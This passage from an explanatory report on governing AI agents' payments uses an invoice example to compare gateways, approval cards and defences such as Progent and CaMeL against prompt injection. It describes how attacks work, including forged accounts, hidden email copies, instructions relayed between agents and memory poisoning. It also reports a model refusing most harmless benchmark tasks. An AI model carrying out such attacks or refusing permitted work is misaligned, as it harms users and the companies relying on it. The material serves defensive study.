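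The simplest check looks for certain words in the user's request. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* lists high-risk actions, such as deleting, cancelling and changing a password, and allows each one only if the request contains a matching word. This check is predictable and takes little computation, and it stops an agent from deleting a file when the user asked for a summary. It works badly for payments, because the word "pay" in Dana's request would match a payment to anyone. For payments, the gateway has to compare the invoice, supplier and amount with the task grant.

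A person or a program has to turn Dana's sentence into that grant. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the user's words (expressed intent), the software's interpretation of them (inferred intent) and the limited record that the server enforces (operational intent). An error in interpretation carries over into the record, so if the software misread 4417 as 4471, the gateway would refuse the payment Dana wanted and allow one she didn't want.

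In Sapien, a language model writes the rules before the agent starts work, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. Sapien takes the request as given, and Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request produces a broad policy that may permit harmful calls. The gateway would have more specific rules to enforce if Dana entered an invoice number in a form instead of typing "sort out Norvik" in a chat.

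### Limits on totals, and checks on results

The €20,000 daily cap works only if the gateway keeps a correct total when calls arrive together. Suppose the department has paid out €18,000 that day and the agent proposes two payments of €1,500 in one response. Each fits under the cap alone, but together they bring the total to €21,000. The gateway therefore has to reserve the money for one call before it considers the next.

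*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) deducts each call from its allowance before the tool runs and doesn't restore the allowance if the call fails. This is sensible for payments, since the payment system may move the money and then lose the connection before reporting success. But a payment that did fail still uses up part of the allowance, which an accounts clerk could restore after checking the bank's records.

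Rate limits help against loops and bursts of calls. *Secure tool calling* recommends pausing a tool when calls suddenly increase or errors pass a threshold, but notes that rate limits can't stop a single harmful call.

The gateway also needs to check what a tool returns, because later decisions may rely on it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes ToolGate, which checks preconditions before a call runs and postconditions before the result may update the facts that the system trusts. When `lookup_vendor` returns Norvik's record, the gateway might require exactly one account number in a valid format before storing it to compare with the payment. Agenra discards the stored value if a later lookup returns a different one. These checks don't remove prompt injections from the result's free text.

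After a payment, the gateway can read the bank's records and confirm that one payment of €3,200 went to the expected account. The money has already left by then, though a quick alert may stop a second payment or give the bank a chance to recall the first. Pan and Hou include a similar verification step in their design, but only 13 of their 85 tools support it.

### Three payments that look normal

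The following three calls come from the real invoice agent while it works for Dana. In the first, a thief has changed the account number on invoice 4417. In the second, the agent finds a notice that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and proposes a €900 payment to renew it. In the third, the invoice is genuine, but someone falsified Norvik's account in the supplier directory last week.

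| Check | Altered invoice | €900 renewal | Falsified directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments fit the schema, amount under €5,000 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Agent may use `create_payment` | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Account matches the supplier's record | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Invoice, supplier and amount match Dana's task | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Daily total stays under €20,000 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

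The gateway blocks the payment because the account on the altered invoice doesn't match the one on record for Norvik. It should also report the blocked payment to accounts payable, since the mismatch could mean fraud or that the supplier has changed banks. Someone should phone Norvik on a number already on file, because a thief who changed the account number on the invoice may have changed the phone number too.

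The renewal passes the destination check because the subscription company is a listed supplier and the account is correct. It is also below the €1,000 at which Dana's company might ask for approval. But it fails because Dana's task covers only invoice 4417. If the gateway gives this reason, the agent can tell Dana that the subscription is about to lapse, and she can decide whether to order a renewal.

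The payment based on the falsified directory passed every check. The thief had phoned the company, claimed to be from Norvik and persuaded a clerk to update the record. The agent then looked up the supplier and paid the account it found, as the company intended. If the agent had instead copied the account from the genuine invoice, the gateway would have refused it, even though it was the correct account. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own system, which follows its lookup rule even when a compromised directory returns the wrong address.

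Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, express the same limitation as an inequality:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe call allowed}) \le \Pr(\hat{c} \ne c) + \Pr(\text{unsafe call allowed} \mid \hat{c} = c)$$

Here $c$ is the true situation and $\hat{c}$ is the situation as recorded in the gateway's data. Better rules reduce only the last term. Tripathi and colleagues blame errors in the data, such as misclassified documents and out-of-date service records, for the unsafe actions that got through in their own tests.

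A company can reduce the other term by protecting the directory. The invoice agent shouldn't be able to edit supplier records, and a second person should confirm any change to a supplier's bank account. The gateway can also hold the first payment after such a change for a person to review. That rule would have stopped the third payment, provided the directory recorded the date of the change.

### Why the sequence matters

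Some harm is visible only across several calls, as in the leak of `lookup_vendor` data through `send_email`. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that ordinary access control can take away either tool, but usually can't block the email based on whether the agent has already read the data.

Payments have the same problem. If the company requires approval above €1,000, an agent could pay invoice 4417 in four instalments of €800 without approval. To catch this, the gateway has to add up all payments for the same invoice and compare the total with the threshold. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls such rules history-based checks and distinguishes them from call checks, which examine a proposed call and its arguments. The history contains only the calls the gateway can observe, which may leave out calls to tools that run on the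 model provider's servers.

Tripathi and colleagues define an agent as reliable only if every step it takes satisfies the rules in force at that step. An agent that breaks a rule by reading the payroll before it pays Norvik therefore fails, even if the payment is correct. The system updates the remaining budget, the approvals and the permitted data as the task proceeds, and checks the next action against them.

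The rules also have to hold when one agent calls another. If agent $i$ delegates to agent $j$, the new limits are

$$T_{i \to j} = T_i \cap T_j, \qquad B_{i \to j} = \min(B_i, B_j), \qquad H_{i \to j} = H_i \lor H_j$$

where $T$ is the set of permitted tools, $B$ is the budget and $H$ states whether the action needs approval. The second agent gets only the tools that both may use and the smaller of the two budgets. If either agent needs approval for an action, the delegated action needs it too, so the invoice agent can't avoid approval by handing a payment to a sub-agent with looser rules.

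Taking the smaller budget doesn't limit total spending when an agent starts several others at once. If the invoice agent has €6,000 left, it could start three sub-agents with €6,000 each, or €18,000 in total. Tripathi and colleagues therefore add a rule that the sub-agents' budgets, plus whatever the parent keeps, can't exceed what the parent had. The three sub-agents could then receive €2,000 each if the parent kept nothing.

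Suppose a company splits the invoice agent into a reader and a payer. If the reader calls the payer directly, the payer loses `create_payment` under the rule on tools, because the reader doesn't have it. The harness would have to start both agents and pass the checked values between them.

Sapien's policy language can express a whole task as a permitted sequence. For invoice 4417, a policy might look like this:

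```
( read_invoice(invoice="4417")
  || lookup_vendor(vendor="Norvik")@record )
. create_payment(invoice="4417", vendor="Norvik", amount_eur=3200,
                 account=PREDICATE(matches_record))
. send_email(to="dana@company.example")
```

The two lines in brackets may run in either order, and a full stop means "then". `record` holds the lookup result, and a short program, `matches_record`, compares the payment's account with it. The gateway allows a call only if it continues a permitted sequence. It blocks a payment made before the lookup, and it blocks a second payment because the task has moved past that step. This policy is probably too strict in not letting the agent read the invoice twice. Its author could allow repeated reading without adding much risk.

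When each call uses up a permission, loosening a policy can block a task that the stricter policy allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues illustrate this with deletions, but it also applies to payments. Suppose the first line of a grant allows one payment to a supplier called Solberg, the second allows one to Norvik, and the gateway counts each payment against the first line that fits. Someone then widens the first line to cover either supplier. If the agent pays Norvik first, that payment uses up the first line, so the agent can no longer pay Solberg but could pay Norvik again. A company should therefore test a changed policy on complete tasks, with the calls in different orders, as well as on single calls.

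### What a person needs to see before approving

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for human approval. A compromised agent must not be able to produce the approval itself, and the approval must cover exactly the action that will run. A "yes" in the agent's chat window may fail the first condition if the agent, or someone else in the chat, can supply the answer. Approval based on the agent's summary of the action may fail the second because the summary can leave something out.

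Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers for an email. In their example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a hidden copy to an attacker and leaves the copy out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, and all refused when they saw a card that the gateway had built from the call itself. This is good evidence that the agent's description hid the attack, but the test involved no people, so it provides little evidence of how carefully a busy clerk would read the card.

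European payment rules already require the code that authorises a remote payment to be tied to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. For agents, *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) adds that the approval request should wait on a channel the agent can neither read nor forge. Agenra uses up each approval before the tool runs, so one approval can't authorise two payments.

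For the payment based on the falsified directory, a useful card might be:

```
Pay Norvik €3,200 for invoice 4417
Account:       ending 4120; replaced the account ending 7947 last week
Order:         €3,200, approved 12 November
Requested by:  Dana, through the invoice agent
Can be undone: no
Sent to you because the supplier's bank account changed recently
```

Everything on this card comes from the call or from company records. The name, amount and order are all correct, so only the line about the account gives an attentive manager a reason to refuse. *Secure tool calling* also recommends showing where the information behind the call came from and how to reverse the action, if it can be reversed.

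### Which calls deserve a person's time

In its March response to NIST, Anthropic (2026) argues that a pause may be worth the friction for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a production database or writing to a large mailing list. It adds that if every action needs approval, the person might as well do the task directly. Pan and Hou require approval for 20 of their 85 tools.

Reading an invoice doesn't need approval. A routine payment that matches an approved order and goes to an unchanged account usually doesn't either, because someone already made the decision when they approved the order. Asking Dana to confirm a payment she requested a minute ago adds little. A rule based only on the €1,000 threshold would require approval for most ordinary invoices the size of Norvik's and miss the €900 renewal.

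It would be better to require a person's approval only for exceptions, such as a new supplier, a recent change of account or an amount that differs from the order. If the department pays 400 invoices a month and 5% are exceptions, the approver has 20 decisions to make instead of 400. The approver should be someone other than Dana, as with a second signature. A high threshold is still useful for unusually large sums, in case the other rules are wrong.

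Approval also has limits that a better card can't remove. Kaptein and colleagues note that a person who approves one action may not know that an earlier step broke a rule. For example, if the agent has emailed Norvik's bank details to a stranger, a manager who later approves a correct payment to Norvik won't find out about the leak.

### Approving by habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the tendency to stop paying close attention to what one is approving. Anthropic's response to NIST warned of this risk for agents that take hundreds of actions in a session. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026).

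That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer might approve nearly as many. In a more informative accompanying experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

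The testers worked in a test environment where their own code wasn't at risk, so they may have been less careful than a manager approving real payments. Anthropic also used the results to promote auto mode, its automated alternative. But the artificial setting doesn't explain the decline within sessions as easily, because it stayed the same throughout.

Auto mode, which uses a model to judge each command, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers refused only six of the dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 (89.6%). A tired reviewer therefore adds very little to an automated check, and neither can replace a fixed rule on which accounts an agent may pay. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

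People also switch off prompts that interrupt them too often. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A gateway for payments shouldn't let the people who must approve them turn off the prompts.

Users pay more attention to plans, rejecting 39% of those the coding agent presents. Some rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger. Still, a plan gives a reviewer one substantial decision instead of dozens of small ones. The accounts department could have a manager approve a list of the day's payments, with recent account changes at the top, and have the gateway refuse any payment that isn't on it.

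The department can also test how well its managers catch bad requests by occasionally adding a harmless one with an obvious fault, such as a payment to the wrong account in a test system. If the managers miss many of these, the company should cut the number of requests before it adds another approval step.

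## What tests of enforcement systems show

Researchers test automated checks by planting attacks in an agent's data and counting how many succeed. They also count how much ordinary work the agent still finishes, since a gateway that refused every call would stop every attack but also block legitimate work.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. Most of the 2026 results use a version with 949 combinations of a task and an attack. The tasks cover office work, banking, travel booking and the chat program Slack. In one banking task, the agent must read a file and make the payment it describes.

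The attacker's text is placed where untrusted text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that after each run, fixed code, rather than a model, checks the simulated workplace for the outcome, such as whether money has moved. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reached their goal, and utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed.

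Results depend heavily on the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without added defences on a version of AgentDojo for cooperating agents. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none of 949 against GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable, because defences tested on fixed attacks generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them. *Bounded Agents* cites a test with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 frontier models complied at least some of the time.

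Utility scores can mislead too. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the simulated workplace with attacks.

### Progent: a model writes the rules and a solver checks the changes

Progent compares every tool call with a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the arguments. The forbidding rules apply first, and a call that matches no rule fails. The agent then receives the reason and can try something else. For invoice 4417, a simplified list might be:

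```
forbid create_payment  when amount_eur > 5000
allow  create_payment  when invoice = "4417" and vendor = "Norvik"
                       and amount_eur <= 3200
```

Few companies could write such a list by hand for every task. In the latest version of the system, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe in *Progent*, a language model writes the first list from the user's request and the available tools, before the agent has read anything hostile. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. But by then it may have read a prompt injection, so Progent doesn't trust the proposals. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

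$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An SMT solver, which checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, searches for a call that the new list would allow and the old one would block. If there is none, the change only narrows the agent's authority and takes effect immediately. Otherwise, the change needs approval. For example, if text on the invoice causes the model to add a rule for another supplier, the solver finds a payment that the old list would have blocked, so the rule does not take effect until it is approved.

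This guarantees that the agent's authority can't grow unnoticed, but not that the rules are right. The list above has no condition on the bank account. If a forged invoice led the model to add the thief's account as a condition, that change would also narrow the rules, so it would take effect without approval. Progent lets a company add permanent rules that the model can't override, and a rule tying each supplier to its recorded account would stop the payment.

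With GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the rules, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while largely preserving utility. To imitate a careless user, the test automatically approved every rule change that expanded the agent's permissions. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so a person would have had few decisions to make. The initial rules alone reduced attack success to 2.5%, which suggests that most of the protection comes from rules written before the agent reads anything. On Agent Security Bench, a benchmark with ten other scenarios, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

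Shi and colleagues also tried three kinds of attack on the model that updates the rules, and these raised the attack success rate only marginally. They left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel, because an attacker who controls the hotel information can falsify it and even a person couldn't tell. That is a reasonable limit for a system that restricts tool calls, but an invoice with an altered account number is the same kind of attack, and it may be the most important one for an accounts department.

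*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write Progent's rules by hand, and that automatic updates still rely on a model to filter out hostile instructions. No attack on Progent succeeded in a comparison in *Bounded Agents* that used handwritten rules.

### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three main parts. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values from it. An interpreter runs the program and makes the calls. For Dana's request, the program might be:

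```
invoice = read_invoice("4417")
amount  = extract("total in euros", invoice)
record  = lookup_vendor("Norvik")
create_payment("4417", "Norvik", record.account, amount)
send_email("dana@company.example", "Paid Norvik")
```

Here `extract` calls the quarantined model. The planning model never receives the invoice text, so that text can't add a line to the program, but it can still change `amount`. The interpreter therefore tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks the tags against a policy before each call. The company could require that an account number come from the vendor record. If the planning model had written the program to take the number from the invoice, the interpreter would refuse the payment. This rule would not stop a payment to an account number from a falsified vendor record.

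The planning model writes its program before it sees any tool output, so it needs to know the format of each tool's results. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to all their tool descriptions, which they consider a modest, one-time job.

### Progent and CaMeL on the same attacks

In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran both systems with GPT-4o mini on 629 AgentDojo attacks and 97 harmless tasks. Their own system, SecureClaw, gives the model reference numbers and short summaries instead of sensitive data, and a separate program carries out approved actions.

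| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.5% | 47.2% | 70.1% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 31.0% | 29.9% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 56.6% | 60.8% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks as the undefended agent. Progent let 24 attacks through and lost about nine points of utility. Under attack, it finished more of the user's tasks than the undefended agent did, probably because an agent that ignores the attacker's instructions is more likely to finish its work. Ma and Schmid had to adapt both rival systems to their test, so the figures may understate how well either performs.

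GPT-4o mini is also a weak planner by current standards, and better models write better plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on each agent in a second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, and measured an average utility loss of 21.6 points across their five models, but only 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

But those agents ran without any policies on the tags, and the policies reduce how many tasks an agent completes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2. It completed 66.7% of them with policies off and 37.5% with policies on. With policies on, it blocked the attack in every run that finished. The account check in the invoice example is one of these policies, so a company that wants CaMeL mainly for payments should expect a drop in completed tasks closer to this one.

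Utility falls because many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data, such as a bill in a file. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose plan can mark a specific untrusted value as trusted. It completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment specified in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request.

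They also sorted the banking attacks by difficulty. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed an action that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so separating the planner from the data was enough to defeat it. A high score on the whole set is therefore weaker evidence that the policies work than it seems.

### Where CaMeL's protection stops

Separating the plan from the data fails if the plan lets the data control what the agent does. One banking task required the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With policies off, CaMeL's planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could determine which one ran. Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks sensitive values. CaMeL marks a variable as sensitive when a line that depends on secret data changes it. If that line doesn't run, the unchanged variable can still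 reveal something about the secret, but CaMeL doesn't mark it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more practical problem for companies that use several agents. They connected an orchestrating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in the database. The first two agents handled it as data, but the orchestrator included it in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats every request as coming from a trusted user, so it sent job applicants' details to an outside address.

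Their remedy gives each agent two inputs, one for instructions and one for data, and refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In their version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the separate inputs. The change lowered utility by another 3.2 points on average on AssetOpsBench. The same weakness is a reason to pass only checked numbers from an agent that reads invoices to an agent that pays them.

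CaMeL's policies normally apply when a call is about to run, so a plan that lacks a required approval may do a lot of work before it fails. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) noted that plans in Python are hard to analyse beforehand. Nikolaou and colleagues translate CaMeL's restricted Python into a diagram of possible steps. A model checker then searches the diagram exhaustively for a path that breaks a rule, such as a requirement that every payment follow a vendor lookup. If it finds such a path, the planner receives it as a counterexample and can repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

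Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because the planner has to anticipate what will appear. The system in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) retained up to 57% of frontier models' performance. Attackers still couldn't add steps to a plan, but a fake button could make the agent follow the wrong branch. CaMeL suits a payment system with typed arguments much better than a website.

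### What each layer adds

Tests of complete systems don't show which part does the work. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* adds and removes checks on the same set of requests. A request $x$ runs only if

$$A(x) = V(x) = P(x) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad R(x) \le \tau$$

$A(x)$ is 1 if the request carries a validly signed credential and 0 if it doesn't. $V(x)$ is 1 if the program due to carry out the action has proved that nobody altered its code, which is known as attestation. $R(x)$ is a risk score from 0 to 100, and $\tau$ is the highest score allowed, set at 75 in the main test. $P(x)$ is 1 if the request satisfies four fixed rules:

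- The role may use this tool.
- Restricted data requires an administrator.
- The data belong to the requester's tenant, meaning the customer or division on whose behalf the request comes.
- A request made through delegation has a trust score of at least 0.65.

The researchers generated 2,000 synthetic requests, of which 1,093 were attacks from eight families. Of the 907 harmless requests, 555 deserved approval, and the rest asked for tools or data beyond the requester's role. They repeated the test on ten such corpora, with these average results:

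| Configuration | Attacks prevented | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based control | 70.5% | 0% |
| Role-based control with tenant binding | 74.3% | 0% |
| External policy with trust rule and risk score | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| External policy and credential check | 77.5% | 4.3% |
| External policy and attestation | 77.5% | 4.3% |
| All checks, with a signed log | 77.5% | 4.3% |

The external policy's attack prevention rate was 6.2 percentage points higher than that of role-based control, but most of that gain came from tenant binding, which an ordinary access list can provide. Compared with a system that already separates tenants, the gain was 2.3 points. In the main corpus, the policy blocked 25 more attacks than that system but refused 26 legitimate requests. A company with poor separation between tenants should fix that before it buys a risk engine.

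Credential checks added 0.8 points, though this understates their value. In the main corpus, eight attackers had a suitable role, tenant and trust score but a forged or borrowed credential, and no other rule caught them. Attestation caught the same requests because the generator had also given each of these attackers an altered program. When the researchers made the credential and program faults independent, 92 such requests passed the policy across the ten corpora. The credential check caught 61, attestation caught 58, and together they caught all 92.

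Much of the rest got through every configuration. In the main corpus, memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in what the agent remembers, succeeded in 57.9% of cases even with all the checks on. Prompt injection succeeded in 46.6%, and attacks through conflicting policies in 48.1%. These requests asked for a permitted tool and permitted data in the right tenant, so only the risk score could stop them:

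$$R = 0.35\,p + 0.25\,u + 0.2\,s + 20\,(1-t)$$

Here $p$ measures suspicious text, $u$ suspicious user behaviour and $s$ the sensitivity of the data, each from 0 to 100, and $t$ is trust from 0 to 1. Suppose the gateway detects an injection in a request with full confidence and sets $p$ to 100. With $u$ and $s$ at 50 and trust at 0.8, the total is 35 + 12.5 + 10 + 4 = 61.5, and the request runs. Only 2.7% of the attacks scored above 75. A company using such a score would do better to block a payment on strong evidence of injection alone.

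The researchers designed the attacks, the baseline and the policy, and the requests were structured records that no model generated. The 46.6% therefore measures what these checks can't detect in this corpus, not how often an injection would succeed against a real agent.

They also built a gateway for AgentDojo with destination binding, which limits where an action can go, and intent binding, which checks that the action fits the user's request. They tested it by replaying the benchmark's reference calls for each attack and task, again without a live model. The gateway blocked 523 of the 588 attacker goals that replay could assess, or 88.9%, and left 91 of the 97 user tasks unaffected. Replay can't show whether a live agent would have completed those 91 tasks, or what it would have tried after a refusal.

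The gateway blocked 143 of 144 attacks in banking and 79 of 120 in travel. Payments suit this kind of check because the attacker needs the money to reach a new account. The gateway missed a phishing link sent to a colleague on Slack because the recipient was legitimate and only the message was harmful. Five of the six tasks it obstructed involved inviting someone whose email address appeared only on a web page.

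### What refusals and delays cost

In the main corpus, the external policy refused 26 of the 555 legitimate requests (4.68%). At that rate, an accounts department that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a month would get about 47 refusals, or about two a day. The trust rule caused 20 of the 26 refusals and the risk threshold caused six, so a more lenient threshold wouldn't have prevented many of them.

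A stricter one has a steep price:

| Threshold | Attacks prevented | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% |
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 75 to 60 raised the prevention rate by 8.42 percentage points and the false denial rate by 13.87 points. In the test, this stopped 92 more attacks and refused 77 more legitimate requests. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* concludes that the stricter setting is better for anyone who considers a successful attack more than about 0.84 times as bad as refusing a legitimate request, which would be almost everyone.

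But the corpus had about two attacks for every legitimate request. If the accounts department sees one attack per 1,000 legitimate calls, the stricter threshold would refuse about 139 more of those calls and stop 0.084 more attacks, or roughly 1,650 extra refusals for each extra attack stopped. If each refusal costs €5 in clerk's time to sort out, stopping one more attack costs about €8,200. That would be worth paying to prevent a theft that reaches the €20,000 daily cap, but not to prevent the loss of a single €3,200 payment.

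Refusals also add up within a task. Paying invoice 4417 takes four calls. If each had an independent 4.68% chance of refusal, about 17% of such tasks would have at least one refusal. The real share may be lower, because a bad rule tends to refuse the same kind of call repeatedly. *Bounded Agents* measured the effect on live agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AgentDojo. Its rules reduced the share of completed tasks by 13.9 percentage points when every action that needed approval failed, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. The remaining loss came from refusals that approval could not override.

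Computing time is a much smaller problem. The fixed rules in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* took less than a thousandth of a millisecond at the median, and the full combination with signatures took about a tenth of a millisecond. *Bounded Agents* reports 0.05 milliseconds for its six conditions. Neither paper's figures include network time. Ma and Schmid measured about 15 milliseconds with the gateway's other work included, compared with 500 to 2,000 milliseconds for a model to respond. Systems that consult another model are slower. Progent queries a model after a tool call to check whether the rules might need to change, which at Ma and Schmid's speeds would take far longer than the rule check. Waiting for human approval takes longer still if, for example, a manager approves payments only twice a day.

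### Fixed rules or a second model

Rules can block an attack even when the agent's own model fails completely. This is the argument for writing them instead of having a second model watch the agent, which some security teams prefer. *Bounded Agents* simulated such a failure by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, in 609 combinations of task and attack. Without the rules, at least 75% of the attempts to send data or money out succeeded in each of the four workplaces, compared with none when the rules were in place. The success rate of other manipulation fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

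Rules also protect weak models as effectively as strong ones. Ma and Schmid ran SecureClaw with five models and tested each on 2,000 attacks from Agent Security Bench. No attack succeeded, even with a small open model. By contrast, when Shi and colleagues compared three trained injection detectors with Progent on AgentDojo, the detectors missed attacks and raised many false alarms.

The best argument for using a model is that some harm is visible only in the content. Fourteen of the 18 attacks that got past the rules in *Bounded Agents* used the same kind of action that the user had asked for. A rule about recipients can't catch a phishing link sent to a colleague. Garby and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the false payment request in the file. To stop it, an agent would have to find the text suspicious. A tracking rule would work only if it prevented the agent from acting on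 any untrusted file, which would also block legitimate tasks. They note that four independently built systems fail on much the same few cases.

Instructions from outsiders can be helpful, but a strict separation of data from instructions discards them. The benchmark AgentDyn includes such instructions, along with longer tasks in shopping and software work. *StepGuard* (2026) uses this benchmark to test a guard model that judges each step before the tool runs. Models have also become better at judging agents' actions. For example, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted.

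That still leaves one dangerous command in nine. Like a model that scans tool descriptions, a guard model can be manipulated by the text it reads, and it may decide differently the next time. Rules can't be manipulated this way, but they can use only what the company has recorded. Better evidence helps both guard models and rules, as it did in the ToolGuardian tests.

A fixed rule is the better choice for checking an account number, an amount or a recipient, because the company usually has a record to compare with the call. It has no such record for the wording of a message, so only a model can help check that automatically. Fixed rules and models also work well together. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 6.8% of Shi and colleagues' tests without any added defence and in 0.5% with Progent.

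When a company combines rules with a guard model, the model should be able to stop a call or send it to a person, but not to allow a call that a rule forbids. The model's mistakes can then delay a payment but can't redirect one. If invoice 4417 contains a line addressed to AI systems, the guard model may detect it and alert accounts payable. If it doesn't, the gateway still blocks payment to any account that isn't Norvik's.

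## Running the framework inside a company

The gateway's check on Norvik's account works only while someone keeps it up to date with the business. Suppliers change banks, providers update their models, and managers ask for higher limits before the holidays. Each time, one person has to decide how to respond and another has to check that decision.

### Who owns the agent, its tools and its rules

In many companies, the security team is accountable for AI agents because nobody chose anyone else. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by the security company Trellix of 600 chief information security officers (CISOs), most of whom count agents as insiders. In the past year, 92% saw their accountability for insider incidents grow, and 69% worry about their own liability.

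Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches, told Zorz that this default is a mistake. He thinks the business leader who approved the use should be responsible for the outcome, and the CISO for the guardrails, including how quickly someone can stop the agent. This division will appeal to the security teams who make up most of his customers, but it is right because a security team can't judge whether paying a disputed invoice is good business.

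| What needs an owner | Owner in the example | What the owner decides |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Head of accounts payable | Which tasks it does, when it goes live and when it retires |
| Each tool, such as `create_payment` | Manager of the payment system | Which version agents may use |
| Each policy, such as the daily cap | Finance director | What the limit is and who gets an exception |

The head of accounts payable has to get invoices paid on time, so someone else should set the daily cap. Similarly, the person who approves a change to a gateway rule shouldn't also install it. The security team should be able to stop any agent without asking its owner, but both should have to agree before it is restarted.

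Auditors describe this kind of separation as three lines. Managers own the risks of their business, specialists such as the security team set minimum controls and challenge the managers, and internal audit reports independently to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors kept this structure when it revised the model in July (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*). A security team that runs the gateway only partly fits this structure, because it operates a control and so can't give the board an independent view of whether that control works. Internal audit should run its own test, for example by submitting an invoice with a wrong account number without warning the security team.

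Many audit departments would struggle to do this. In late 2025, APRA, which regulates Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds, examined some of the largest. It found that many of their internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents (APRA, 2026).

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Singapore government agency IMDA, includes companies' reports on their own programmes. In one, PwC Singapore divides responsibility for a report-drafting agent among four parties. A use case owner answers for whether the use is appropriate, and a technology risk team advises on controls. The developers build and monitor the agent, and they manage changes of model so that users don't have to notice them. Staff who rely on a draft must check it.

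### When a provider runs the agent

If the company rents the invoice agent instead of running it itself, the provider takes over some of the work. The table divides the work between the company and the provider as OpenAI's guide does.

| Duty | Company runs the agent | Provider runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the model | Provider | Provider |
| Securing the harness and its servers | Company | Provider |
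| Protecting stored credentials | Company | Provider, if its platform stores them |
| Deciding who may use the agent, and on which data | Company | Company |
| Setting the agent's authority and requiring approvals | Company | Company |

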